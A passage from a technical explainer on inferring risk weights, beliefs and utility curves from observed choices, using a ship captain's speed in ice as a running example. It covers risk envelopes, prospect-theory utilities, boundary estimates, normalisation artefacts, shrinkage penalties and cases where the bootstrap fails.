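The second rule lets the captain keep her lateness penalty outside the CVaR calculation. Value at risk, the loss an agent exceeds with no more than a set probability, breaks the fourth rule. If two ships each have an independent 4% chance of losing 100, the value at risk at the 95% level is 0 for each ship. But the chance of at least one loss is 7.84%, so the value at risk for the pair is 100.

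Every coherent measure can also be described as a worst case over a set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope. The agent judges each choice by the distribution in the set that gives the worst expected outcome. For the captain who averages the worst third, the envelope at 9 knots contains every collision probability from 0 to 0.54. The worst is 0.54, three times the true figure, so she behaves just like a captain who averages over all outcomes but believes collisions are three times as likely.

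### Changing the stakes and the odds

An analyst can separate the explanations by changing the stakes or what the captain knows. In the next table, the true loss from a collision is 50 and the true value of p is 0.01. Speeds are in knots, and r = 2 except in the last column.

| Why her weight is 1.5 | Usual conditions | Insurance pays half the damage | She learns that p is 0.01 | Ice of grade 4 |
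|---|---|---|---|---|
| She counts damage at three times its cost | 9 | 10.5 | 9 | 6 |
| She believes that p is 0.03 | 9 | 10.5 | 11 | 12 |
| She averages the worst third of outcomes | 9 | 10.5 | 9 | 12 |
| Her disutility is L + L²/25 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 6 |

Halving the stakes identifies only the captain with the curved disutility, because the other three captains' weights shrink in proportion to the loss. Telling the captains the true probability identifies only the one with the mistaken belief, if she accepts the correction.

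In heavy ice, the second and third captains stop slowing down. Once exposure passes 33.3, the second thinks a collision is certain, and the third sees only collisions in her worst third of outcomes. Going faster then adds no risk in their view, so their penalty is 50 at 12 knots and 54 at 6 knots. The last three columns together distinguish all four captains. A record of crossings with fixed stakes, undisclosed odds and moderate ice contains only the first column.

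The choice of explanation also affects predictions about large losses. The captain with the curved disutility counts a loss of 50 as 150, but a loss of 5,000 as more than a million. Singh and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that under expected utility in general, a little risk aversion over moderate losses implies an implausible amount over large ones.

### Inferring a set of probabilities

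Expected utility also assumes that the agent has a single belief about the odds, and an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that people often don't. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People offered $10 for drawing a red ball prefer the first urn, and they also prefer it when the prize is for black. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but an envelope in which the urn's share of red balls runs from 0.4 to 0.6 does. A bet on either colour from that urn is then worth $4 in the worst case, compared with $5 from the first.

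Majumdar, Singh and colleagues proposed a way to infer the envelope from choices, and Singh and colleagues extended it. When the costs are known, the method starts with every possible probability distribution and uses each observed choice to rule some out.

1. The KKT conditions pick out the distributions under which the observed choice would have been best.
2. A linear programme finds the highest expected cost of the choice under any of those distributions.
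3. The method removes every distribution under which the choice would have cost more than that. The agent's own worst case cannot exceed this figure, so her envelope cannot contain any of the distributions removed.

A captain faces thick ice with probability q, and thick ice adds 5 to her cost for each knot of speed. She sails at 9 knots, which is best if 9 − 12 + 5q = 0, so q = 0.6. A higher q would raise the expected cost of that choice, so the method removes all values above 0.6. On another day she can book an icebreaker for x hours, which costs ½x² and saves her 5x if the ice is thick. She books one hour, which is best if q = 0.2. This time a lower q would raise the expected cost of her choice, so the method removes all values below 0.2.

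The remaining range runs from 0.2 to 0.6. A risk-neutral captain with one fixed belief would have revealed the same q both times. The analyst needs some choices in which the event leaves the captain worse off and others in which it leaves the captain better off to find both ends of the range.

Singh and colleagues prove that, if the costs are known and strictly convex, choices from enough different situations eventually narrow the estimated envelope to a set that predicts the agent's actions exactly. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, about 20 choices brought the estimate close to the true envelope.

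If the weights in the cost function are also unknown, each probability appears only multiplied by a weight, and the method can bound only these products. The analyst can then try to separate the probabilities from the weights by using the fact that each set sums to one. But this requires choices that give information about every product. For example, if a captain risks damage only in thick ice, her choices give no information about the product of the damage weight and the probability of clear water, so the analyst cannot separate her probabilities from her weights.

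### The driving experiment

Singh and colleagues tested a version of the method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly carried on (probability 0.3), accelerated (0.3), braked (0.3) or changed lanes (0.1). Participants knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to provide training data and another for test data.

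The researchers fitted the envelope and the cost weights together by maximum likelihood. Removing distributions one choice at a time does not work well here, because the analyst sees only how a driver responded to the manoeuvre that occurred, not how she would have responded to the other three. They compared the fitted model with a risk-neutral model that used the true probabilities. The table shows how much the risk-sensitive model reduced prediction errors for three of the participants.

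| Participant | Inferred view of the leading car | Error in distance | Error in relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, who stayed about six car lengths back | Braking has a probability of about 0.5 to 0.85 | 22.0% lower | 23.1% lower |
| 5, who often braked early | Braking is very unlikely, acceleration uncertain | 13.3% lower | 14.3% lower |
| 4, who stayed about three car lengths back | No marked bias or uncertainty | 2.6% lower | 0.3% higher |

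The distance error fell for all ten participants, by 10.6% on average. Because these errors were measured on the test minute, the risk-sensitive model's extra flexibility in fitting the training data cannot explain the gain.

The comparison still does not separate risk aversion from belief. The risk-neutral model had to use probabilities that the participants never saw. If a risk-neutral driver thought that the leading car braked 60% of the time, the flexible model would also predict her better. A fairer comparison would use a risk-neutral model with freely fitted probabilities. Singh and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the undisclosed odds make the setting ambiguous, although participants may have learned them in practice.

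The experiment also shows how much an inferred weight can depend on the assumed attitude to risk. For participant 5, the weight on being too close to the leading car was 0.19 in the risk-neutral model and 0.07 in the risk-sensitive one, while the weight on falling behind rose from 0.23 to 0.64. Participant 2's weight on being too close nearly doubled, from 0.047 to 0.092, although the researchers call this participant's weights extremely similar in the two models.

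### Recovering the shape of a utility function

Prospect theory, from psychology, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019) estimate such a value function in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. It assigns k₊·yᶻ to a gain of y and −k₋·yᶻ to a loss of y, and the exponent z can differ between gains and losses.

With k₊ = 1, k₋ = 2 and both exponents at ½, a gain of 100 is worth 10 and a loss of 100 is worth −20. A certain loss of 50 is worth −14.1, while an even chance of losing 100 is worth −10, so this agent prefers the gamble to the certain loss. If a captain's reference point is arriving on time, she may take more risks with ice on days when she is already late. An analyst who assumed risk neutrality would infer that she cared less about ice on those days.

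Their model agent learns by trial and error, and passes each surprise, the difference between what it received and what it expected, through the value function. The inverse method calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the agent's choice probabilities, then adjusts the parameters to bring those probabilities closer to the observed choices. The plain power curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, so they add a small constant to keep the slope finite. They evaluate the method on Grid World, a standard test problem in which an agent moves between squares.

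To fit such a model, the analyst needs choices over gains and losses of several sizes. A gain of 100 is worth 10 if k₊ = 1 and z = ½, but also if k₊ = 0.1 and z = 1, and the analyst can distinguish these cases only from choices over gains of other sizes. The analyst also has to know or assume the reference point.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, take the reward as known and infer a utility function U of the total reward over an episode, without assuming a formula for the curve. An agent with a curved utility may act differently in the same state depending on how much reward she has already collected. In their example, a person with nothing so far may prefer a certain €50 to a gamble on €150, while a person with €1,000 in hand may take the gamble. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods cannot represent this because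 they assume that the agent's choices depend only on the current state.

An agent's choices at different odds let us trace her utility curve. Let U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 100. If she takes a certain 40 over a 50% chance of 100, then U(40) is at least 50. If she switches to the gamble when the chance reaches 60%, then U(40) is at most 60. Smaller steps in the odds narrow this range, and other certain amounts give other points on the curve.

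Lazzati and Metelli prove that observing the best behaviour under every possible set of rewards and transition probabilities would determine U exactly. One environment is generally not enough, because two utilities can fit the behaviour observed there but share no optimal policy once the rewards or the probabilities change. Behaviour in an environment without chance gives no information about U, because the largest total reward is then best under any increasing utility.

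They also asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a small five-step problem with money at stake. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already collected. This supports the form of the model, but it cannot show whether the inferred utilities are accurate, since nobody knew the participants' true utilities.

Laboratory markets allow a more direct check, because experimenters can tell each buyer what a good is worth to her. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*, used records from over 9,000 such markets to infer buyers' valuations and their attitude to risk together. They assume that a buyer values an uncertain return R at

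−(1/γ)·log(average of exp(−γR))

where a positive γ means risk aversion and a negative one risk seeking. An even chance of 100 or nothing is worth about 24.6 if γ = 0.025 and 75.4 if γ = −0.025.

The captain's problem also arises in auctions. A risk-averse buyer who values the good at 100 may bid 90 to be sure of getting it, and a risk-seeking buyer who values it at 200 may bid the same in the hope of a bargain. When Qian and Yu set γ to 0.025, they systematically underestimated the true valuations, and −0.025 worked better. Their full method had an average error of 22.6, compared with 56.6 for the best alternative they tested.

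This separation is possible if we assume that all buyers share the same γ and that their beliefs about the market match a model trained on past bids. Differences between buyers' bids in similar conditions must then come mainly from their valuations. If one buyer is less risk-averse than the rest, the method will probably underestimate how much she values the good.

### Choices between stated gambles

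An analyst who can ask questions can state the odds and the losses. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, let the analyst set the probabilities the agent faces and observe which action the agent chooses. The analyst starts with a finite list of candidates, each pairing a cost function with a risk measure. If the true pair is on the list, enough randomly designed questions will identify it, and well-designed questions will identify it faster.

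*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) extends the approach to a wider family of risk measures and to agents who sometimes answer against their own preferences. Each measure in the family has a distortion function h, which transforms the probability of losing at least a given amount. A collision with a loss of 50 and probability q counts as 50·h(q). The ordinary average has h(q) = q, and the captain who averages the worst third has h(q) = 3q, capped at 1. Other choices of h give value at risk and measures of spread.

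In each question, the agent chooses between two portfolios with stated chances of each loss. The method usually picks the question that best separates the two leading candidate distortion functions, then raises the probability of every candidate that agrees with the answer. Liu and colleagues prove that some pair of losses separates any two distortion functions unless one is a multiple of the other. The questions must therefore vary both the size and the chance of the losses. Similar functions are hard to tell apart. Halving the largest difference between two of them can cut the power of the best question to a quarter.

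In simulations, the method identified the right measure after about 100 questions, even when the agent followed its own preference only 60% of the time. The researchers also tested cases where the true measure was not on the list of candidates. When the agent averaged the worst 5% of outcomes, the method settled on the nearest candidate, the average of the worst 10%, with a probability that approached 1. They count this as a success because the two measures are close. But for a 3% chance of losing 50, the chosen measure gives a risk of 15, half the 30 given by the agent's own measure.

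## Interior and boundary solutions

The analyst sets the range of values that a risk weight can take. If the best-fitting value lies outside that range, the estimate falls on the boundary, often at 0 or 1. An agent's choice can also fall on a boundary, such as a speed limit, and such a choice still puts a bound on the weight. A boundary estimate may reflect the agent's priorities, but it may also come from gaps in the data or errors in the model.

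### Choices at a limit

Three captains each minimise ½(v − 12)² + w·r·v, with different weights.

| Conditions | Speed | What the speed implies |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2, no speed limit | 9 knots | w = 1.5 |
| r = 4, no speed limit | 0 knots | w ≥ 3 |
| r = 2, legal limit of 10 knots | 10 knots | w ≤ 1 |

The captain at 9 knots was free to go faster or slower, so her speed fixes the weight exactly.

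The captain who has stopped could only have changed her speed by increasing it. At zero speed, her cost changes at the rate 4w − 12 as her speed rises. She would start moving if that rate were negative, so w is at least 3. Her choice sets no upper limit on w, since she would also stay stopped with a weight of 30.

The captain at the legal limit could only have gone slower. At that limit, her cost changes with speed at the rate 2w − 2. If this rate were positive, she would slow down to reduce her cost, so w is at most 1 and may be 0.

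The analyst cannot tighten these bounds by choosing a different loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove that, in convex problems, the suboptimality gap and the squared distance are both zero exactly when the observed choice is optimal. Both are therefore zero for the stopped captain at every weight of 3 or more.

Statisticians call an observation censored if they know only that the true value lies beyond some point. If a medical trial ends after five years, researchers know only that a patient who is still alive survived at least that long. A ship's observed speed of zero is censored in the same sense, because the value of 12 − w·r may be below zero.

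Treating a censored value as exact biases the estimate. A captain with a weight of 4 does 8 knots where r = 1, 4 knots where r = 2, and stops where r = 4. Fitting the plain formula to all three speeds by least squares gives an estimate of 3.24. The estimate is too low because, at a weight of 4, the formula gives −4 knots in the heaviest ice, and a lower weight brings that prediction closer to the observed 0. If the forward problem includes the limit at zero, a weight of 4 fits all three speeds.

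The opposite mistake is to treat a boundary choice as an interior one. A stopped ship's recorded speed can only be wrong by being too high, for example when its satellite position jitters. If the readings average 0.2 knots where r = 4, the formula returns exactly 2.95, which looks precise but is below the true bound. When Pant and colleagues calculate speeds from positions, they avoid this mistake by counting a ship as stationary if it moved less than 50 metres between reports.

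The bound that a stop places on the weights also depends on why the ship stopped. The captain may be waiting for a berth rather than avoiding ice. Pant and colleagues set the preferred speed of a stopped ship to zero, which makes stopping the best choice under any weights, so the stop gives no bound.

### Combining one-sided bounds

Several boundary choices by the same agent can confine the weight to a narrow range. Suppose three records of one captain all show her speed at a limit. In ice of grade 1 she sails at the legal limit of 10 knots, which gives w ≤ 2. She does the same in grade 1.25, which gives w ≤ 1.6. In grade 8 she stops, which gives w ≥ 1.5. Her weight is therefore between 1.5 and 1.6, although each record alone gives only an upper or a lower bound.

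Only the tightest bound on each side matters, so this range depends on two records. If she stopped because of an engine fault, the lower bound disappears. If the ice of grade 1.25 was really grade 1.5, the upper bound falls to 1.33 and no weight fits all three records.

In linear programmes, the best choice usually lies on the boundary. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, show that if the permitted region is bounded and the costs come from a continuous distribution, the best choice is almost certainly a single corner of the region. The costs that make a given corner optimal form a cone, so multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves that corner optimal.

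For example, the shipping manager who has to move at least 10 thousand tonnes sends 6 thousand through the ice, the most that route can take, and 4 thousand past the whales. Suppose the whale route also has a limit of 12 thousand tonnes. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) proves that a corner minimises the objective if and only if no neighbouring corner has a lower objective value, so each neighbour of the manager's choice gives a one-sided bound on her risk weights.

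- One neighbour sends nothing through the ice and 10 past the whales. Her choice costs no more than this if the icy route costs no more per tonne than the whale route.
- The other sends 6 through the ice and 12 past the whales. Her choice costs no more than this if the cost of the whale route is not negative.

If both weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the weight on the icy route can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Watching her repeat the choice every day for a year would not narrow the range. Ahmadi and colleagues simulated repeated, noisy observations of one decision with ten components. As the number of observations rose from 10 to 10,000, the median error in the estimated decision fell from 1.5 to 0.06, but the estimated weights came no closer to the true ones.

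Observing the agent's choices under new conditions narrows the range of possible weights. Suppose the agent prefers the route with the lower weighted hazard, where the weight is α for ice and 1 − α for whales. When both hazards have an intensity of 1, the agent fills the icy route, so α ≤ 1 − α, or α ≤ 0.5. Later the whale hazard drops to 0.5 while the ice hazard stays at 1, and the agent sends everything past the whales, so α ≥ 0.5(1 − α), or α ≥ ⅓. Together, the two choices put α between ⅓ and 0.5.

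Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, take the narrowest round cone that contains all the compatible costs and measure the remaining uncertainty by the angle between its axis and its side. The manager's second choice reduces this angle from 22.5 to 9.2 degrees. They prove that treating the axis as the true costs minimises the worst possible loss on a new decision. On their scale from 0 to 1, that loss is the sine of the angle, so it falls from 0.38 to 0.16.

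The axis is hard to compute in general. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, propose instead using convex optimisation to find the costs farthest from the sides of the compatible cone. Each side comes from a recorded choice, so costs well inside the cone are more likely to remain compatible despite a small error in the records. With two weights, both rules give α = 0.42. This is a sensible working value, but 0.34 and 0.49 fit the manager's choices equally well.

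Other methods return a side of the cone. Suppose a contract requires the manager to send at least 3 thousand tonnes through the ice, and the recorded choice is 3.1 through the ice and 7.5 past the whales. The contract's minimum is the nearest constraint, so the nearest-constraint method of Chan and colleagues gives a weight of 1 on ice and 0 on whales. At the nearby corner of 3 and 7, any weight on ice from 0.5 to 1 would fit. The method allows this whole range only if it moves the record exactly onto the corner.

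### When an estimated weight goes to 0 or 1

If the analyst estimates α by minimising the total suboptimality gap, the slope of the gap at α = 0 and α = 1 determines whether the estimate is at one of these boundaries. The gap is convex in α, so it cannot rise and then fall. The minimum is therefore at 0 if the gap rises or stays level as α leaves 0, and at 1 if the gap is still falling as α reaches 1.

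For two risks A and B with weights α and 1 − α, the slope is the observed total of A − B minus the total the model predicts. The estimate of α is therefore 0 if the observed total is at least as high as the model predicts for α = 0, and 1 if it is no higher than the model predicts for α = 1.

Suppose a captain crosses waters with ice 1 and whales 3. The model predicts a speed of 12 − α − 3(1 − α), or 9 + 2α. Since α lies between 0 and 1, the model can only predict speeds from 9 to 11 knots.

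| Observed speed | Estimate of α | Slope of the gap there | α without the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 knots | 0 | +1 | −0.25 |
| 10 knots | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11.5 knots | 1 | −1 | 1.25 |

A slope well away from zero at the edge suggests that the model is wrong. If a captain gave ice a weight of 1 and whales a weight of 0, she would travel at 11 knots and the slope would be zero, apart from noise. At 11.5 knots, the best fit would be a weight of −0.25 on whales, as if she preferred to put them at risk. More likely, she cares only a little about either hazard, which the model cannot represent because its weights must sum to one.

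### Five causes of a boundary estimate

An estimate of 0 or 1 can arise in at least five ways, and only the one in the first row of the table is evidence that the agent doesn't care about a risk.

| Cause | Example | True weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real indifference | The captain does 12 knots in every grade of ice | 0 on ice | 0 on ice |
| Absent hazard | Every crossing is in open water | 1.5 on ice | Any value, including 0 if the search starts there |
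| Wrong functional form | The analyst assumes that whale risk grows with the square of speed, but it grows in proportion to speed | 0.5 on ice, 0.5 on whales | 1 on ice, 0 on whales |
| Wrong baseline | The captain prefers 13 knots, the analyst assumes 12, and she does 12.5 where r = 1 | 0.5 on ice | 0 on ice |
| Normalisation | The weights must sum to one, but the captain ignores both hazards | 0 on ice, 0 on whales | 1 on the weaker hazard |

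To show real indifference, the records need crossings with and without the hazard, on which the captain was free to change speed.

In the example of a wrong functional form, the ice penalty is 2v, the true whale penalty is v, and the captain travels at 10.5 knots. With the correct penalties, the model predicts a speed of 11 − α, so α is 0.5. If the analyst writes the whale penalty as ¼v², the predicted speed rises from 8 knots at α = 0 to 10 knots at α = 1. Every prediction is now slower than the observed speed, so the estimate goes to 1, which puts no weight on whales and gives the closest prediction.

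Pant and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data. Part of their whale penalty grows with a power of speed. Using the same ship records each time, their model put nearly all the weight on whales with an exponent of 1 and nearly all of it on ice with an exponent of 3, so the exponent alone moved the solution from one edge to the other. They chose 2, which fitted best and which they considered most plausible.

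A baseline can also include the response that the analyst wants to measure. If the analyst replaces the fixed 12 knots with the captain's typical speed in each grade of ice, 12 − 1.5r, the captain's speeds match the baseline exactly and the estimated weight on ice is 0. Pant and colleagues predict their baseline partly from ice concentration, so it may already include some of the slowing that a weight on ice should explain.

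A normalisation can produce a boundary estimate even when the choice is exactly optimal. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example in which an agent picks two numbers, x and y, to minimise their weighted sum, where x cannot be negative and y cannot exceed x. She picks 0 for both. A positive weight on y would lead her to lower y without limit, so the weight on y must be zero or negative, and the two weights must sum to at least zero. If the analyst also requires non-negative weights that sum to one, the only possible estimate is 1 on x and 0 on y. This estimate is unique, but the choice is equally consistent with an agent who wants y to be large and one who is indifferent to it.

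### A weight on a hazard that was never there

Normalising the weights can make an agent appear to care about a hazard it never encountered. Suppose the weights on two hazards must sum to one, the first hazard is absent, and the second has an intensity of 2. The captain ignores both and sails at 12 knots.

With weight α on the first hazard, the model predicts

v = 12 − α·0 − (1 − α)·2 = 10 + 2α

and the suboptimality gap is

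½(12 − 10 − 2α)² = 2(1 − α)²

The gap falls from 2 at α = 0 to 0 at α = 1, so the estimate puts all the weight on the absent hazard. An analyst might report that the captain cares only about that hazard, when she cares about neither. Because the weights must sum to one, the model can represent her indifference to the second hazard only by putting all the weight on the first.

The usual warning signs are missing. The fit is perfect, the slope at the edge is zero, and a thousand more crossings in the same conditions would give the same answer. The error appears only when conditions change. When the first hazard has an intensity of 2 and the second is absent, the fitted model predicts 10 knots, but she does 12. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues require that the measured features of a decision not all be zero whatever the agent does, but this condition still allows one hazard among several to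 be absent.

Dropping the sum-to-one rule solves the problem. With weights a and b, the predicted speed is 12 − 0·a − 2b knots. The captain's speed of 12 knots therefore gives b = 0 but leaves a undetermined, because a has no effect on the prediction.

The artefact can also occur at an interior solution. If the captain's true weight on the second hazard is 0.3, she sails at 11.4 knots, and the estimate gives the absent hazard a weight of 0.7. That weight is 1 minus the estimated weight on the second hazard, regardless of how much she cares about the absent one. The same arithmetic applies to some of the ships in the Arctic study that had weights near 0 on whales but rarely met any.

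### What logit parameters do near the edge

A common way to keep a weight between 0 and 1 is to estimate an unrestricted number η and convert it with the logistic function:

α = e^η / (1 + e^η)

Pant and colleagues use a parameter η to set the weights, with α as the weight on ice and 1 − α as the weight on whales. The weights are equal at η = 0. At η = 5, α is 0.993, and at η = 10 it is 0.99995. It approaches 1 as η grows but does not reach 1 at any finite η.

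The conversion flattens the loss near the edges. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to η is the slope with respect to α multiplied by α(1 − α), a factor of about 0.01 at α = 0.99. In the absent-hazard example, raising η from 5 to 10 reduces the gap by less than 0.0001. The search therefore stops when it reaches its tolerance or a limit on η, and the difference between α = 0.993 and α = 0.99995 may reflect only the software's settings.

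Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, estimated the strength of American professional basketball teams from 262 games, using the logistic function to give the probability of a win. The Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games, so their best-fitting strength is minus infinity. Standard software gave no warning and reported a strength of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97. Taken at face value, those figures provide no evidence that the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games, were the stronger team.

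The same thing happens to a risk weight if a captain always makes the same choice. Suppose an icy route has 2 units of exposure, an open route has 2 days of delay, each with a penalty of 1, and she takes the open route on all 17 voyages. Under the maximum-entropy model, the log-odds of taking the icy route are 2 − 2w, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. Her choices support only a lower bound. With any weight below 1.82, she would have less than a 5% chance of taking the open route 17 times in a row.

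### Shrinkage towards equal weights

Analysts often add a penalty to the loss to keep such estimates finite. Kosmidis and Firth study a penalty that favours parameters under which the outcomes are uncertain. They prove that it keeps every parameter estimate finite in logistic regression and pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half. For a simple proportion, the penalty has the same effect as adding half a success and half a failure to the data.

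With this penalty, the captain's 17 voyages give a weight of 2.78. If she had made 170 voyages and taken the open route every time, the weight would be 3.92. She is equally consistent in both records, so the exact weight depends on the penalty and the number of voyages as well as on her preferences.

Pant and colleagues add a penalty λ·η² for each logit parameter η, where λ sets its strength. The penalty is smallest at η = 0, so it pulls both weights towards one half. The next table shows the result of applying the penalty to the captain who ignores both hazards and never meets the first.

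| Penalty λ per crossing | Estimated weight on the absent hazard |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.55 |

The true weight on both hazards is zero in every row. A stronger penalty makes the estimate look more moderate, and a reader could easily mistake 0.55 for evidence that she balances the two risks. The penalty would also pull a correct estimate of 0 or 1 away from the boundary.

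The meaning of equal weights depends on the units of each hazard, so they are not a neutral starting point. Pant and colleagues divide each risk term by the 95th percentile of its observed values. With this scaling, equal weights make ice risk at its 95th percentile count as much as whale risk at its 95th percentile, though the ships' captains may not consider the two equally bad.

When the loss is summed over crossings and λ is fixed, the penalty matters most for groups with few records, because the gap grows with the number of crossings and the penalty doesn't. If the captains in two fleets all ignore both hazards, the estimated weight on the absent hazard could be 0.96 for the first fleet and 0.74 for the second, only because the first made a hundred times as many crossings.

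## Bootstrap intervals and when they fail

Another hundred crossings by the same captain would give a slightly different estimate of her risk weight. Analysts often use the bootstrap to judge how different it could be. This method treats the data as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) reviews when it works and when it fails.

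### The procedure

With n recorded crossings, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Draw n crossings at random from the record, putting each one back before the next draw. Some crossings then appear several times and others not at all.
2. Estimate the weight from this resample, using the same method as for the original data.
3. Repeat the first two steps several hundred times or more.
4. Sort the estimates and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% percentile interval.

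Suppose the captain prefers 12 knots and makes 100 crossings where r = 1. Wind, traffic and other influences add noise with a standard deviation of 3 knots to each speed. If she averages 10.5 knots, the estimated weight is 1.5. The average of 100 speeds has a standard error of 3/√100, or 0.3, and the resampled estimates vary by about this much around 1.5. The interval is therefore roughly 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.3, or 0.91 to 2.09.

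The parametric bootstrap changes only the first step. The analyst simulates new crossings from the fitted model, here with speeds of 10.5 knots plus random noise, instead of resampling the observed ones. Both versions give nearly the same interval in this example, but they can differ greatly when an estimate lies at the edge of its range.

If 1,000 analysts each observed a separate set of 100 crossings, about 950 of their 95% intervals should contain the true weight. Horowitz cites Mammen's theorem that the bootstrap reproduces an average's true variation in large samples if and only if the average, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution. Estimates well inside their range usually meet this condition, but estimates at a boundary don't.

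### Resampling whole agents and voyages

Drawing crossings one at a time assumes that they are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 crossings come from ten captains with the same risk weight, who made ten crossings each. Each captain habitually sails faster or slower than the model predicts, and these differences have a standard deviation of 2 knots across captains. The remaining noise has a variance of 5, so the total variance is 4 + 5 = 9 and the standard deviation of a single speed is still 3 knots.

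The true standard error is now √(4/10 + 5/100), or 0.67, because the data contain only ten independent habits. Resampling single crossings still gives about 0.3, and the resulting 95% interval contains the true weight only about 60% of the time. The cluster bootstrap removes most of this error by resampling captains and keeping all ten of each captain's crossings together. *Randomized Controlled Trials without Data Retention* (2021) recommends it as one of the most robust ways to allow for dependence. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), such methods allow any dependence between choices within a cluster, but they assume that the clusters are independent and that the analyst knows which choices belong to which cluster.

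The same applies to sequences of actions, where each state depends on the one before. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, used the bootstrap to judge estimates of one policy's performance made from another policy's data. Their experiments showed that analysts should resample whole trajectories rather than single transitions. For records without complete trajectories, *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using the problem's Markov structure to generate the bootstrap data.

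Choosing the right cluster takes judgement. Pant and colleagues resample short tracks, each containing one ship's reports from one grid cell on one day. This keeps together reports that are typically about a minute apart. But if a ship's master keeps the same habits from day to day, that ship's tracks from different days are not independent, and the interval will be too narrow.

Resampling whole ships would avoid that problem, but it works poorly with only a few ships. With three, only ten different resamples are possible, and on average one resample in nine consists of a single ship repeated three times.

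### Smaller resamples and fixed starting points

Re-estimating a model a thousand times on millions of records is slow, so analysts sometimes use smaller resamples. Hao and colleagues sped up their calculations by about a factor of ten in this way. But smaller samples give more variable estimates. If the analyst draws 25 of the captain's 100 crossings each time, the resampled weights have a standard error of 0.6 instead of 0.3. The analyst should therefore shrink each estimate's distance from the original one:

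rescaled estimate = ŵ + √(m/n)·(w* − ŵ)

Here ŵ is the original estimate, w* is the estimate from a resample, m is the size of the resample and n is the size of the full data set. With m = 25 and n = 100, the rescaling halves every distance between w* and ŵ. When whole clusters are resampled, m and n count clusters rather than single choices.

A fixed penalty that pulls weights towards equality also needs rescaling. If a resample is a quarter the size of the original dataset, the penalty counts four times as much relative to the summed loss, so the resampled weights cluster too close to one half unless the analyst divides the penalty by four. Pant and colleagues cap the size of their resamples and use this kind of penalty, but their published algorithm has no step for either correction.

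Starting each bootstrap search from the full-data estimate saves time but can miss other solutions. Suppose the loss has one minimum at a risk weight of 0.2 and another, almost as low, at 1.4. In many resamples the second may fit better, but a local search that starts at 0.2 will usually stay near it. The interval might then run from 0.1 to 0.3, although the data support 1.4 nearly as well.

A convex suboptimality gap avoids this problem, but a range of weights can still minimise it equally well. If the captain made all her crossings in open water, every resample also contains only open-water crossings. A thousand searches that start at an ice weight of 1.5 then all stay there, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 1.5, even though the data contain no information about the weight. Starting each search from several widely spaced values would expose both problems.

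### A mean that cannot be negative

Even with independent choices and a perfect search, the bootstrap can fail if the true weight lies on a boundary. Donald Andrews gave the standard example in *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap* (1997) and *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary* (2000). The data are normally distributed and the analyst knows that their mean cannot be negative, so the best estimate of the mean is the sample average if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

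The captain's weight fits this example if she ignores the hazard, so that her true weight is 0. Her average speed over 100 crossings is then as likely to be slightly above 12 knots as slightly below. The raw estimate, 12 minus her average speed, is therefore negative half the time, in which case the analyst reports 0. A correct bootstrap would also return 0 in half of its resamples, but the actual share depends on which 100 crossings the analyst saw.

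| Raw estimate | Reported weight | Share of resampled weights equal to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 84% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 16% |

More data doesn't help. With 10,000 crossings the standard error falls to 0.03, but raw estimates of −0.03 and 0.03 are then as likely as −0.3 and 0.3 were before, and they give the same shares of 84% and 16%. Andrews calls the bootstrap inconsistent because its distribution doesn't converge to the estimate's true sampling distribution as the sample grows.

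An inconsistent bootstrap may still give usable intervals. Andrews found that two kinds of percentile interval contain a true mean of zero more often than they should. Wang, Marriott and Li (2017), in *Asymptotic coverage probabilities of bootstrap percentile confidence intervals for constrained parameters*, calculated the exact coverage of the parametric version. A nominal 90% interval covers the true value 95% of the time when that value is near the boundary, and 90% of the time when it is further away.

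In the captain's case, a 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.3, or 0.49, on each side of the reported weight, cut off at 0. Since the reported weight is never negative, the upper end is never below 0.49. A true weight under 0.49 therefore cannot lie above the interval, and it lies below the interval in 5% of samples, so coverage is 95%. Once the true weight exceeds 0.49, it can fall on either side of the interval, and coverage drops to 90%. With 10,000 crossings, the drop occurs at a true weight of 0.049.

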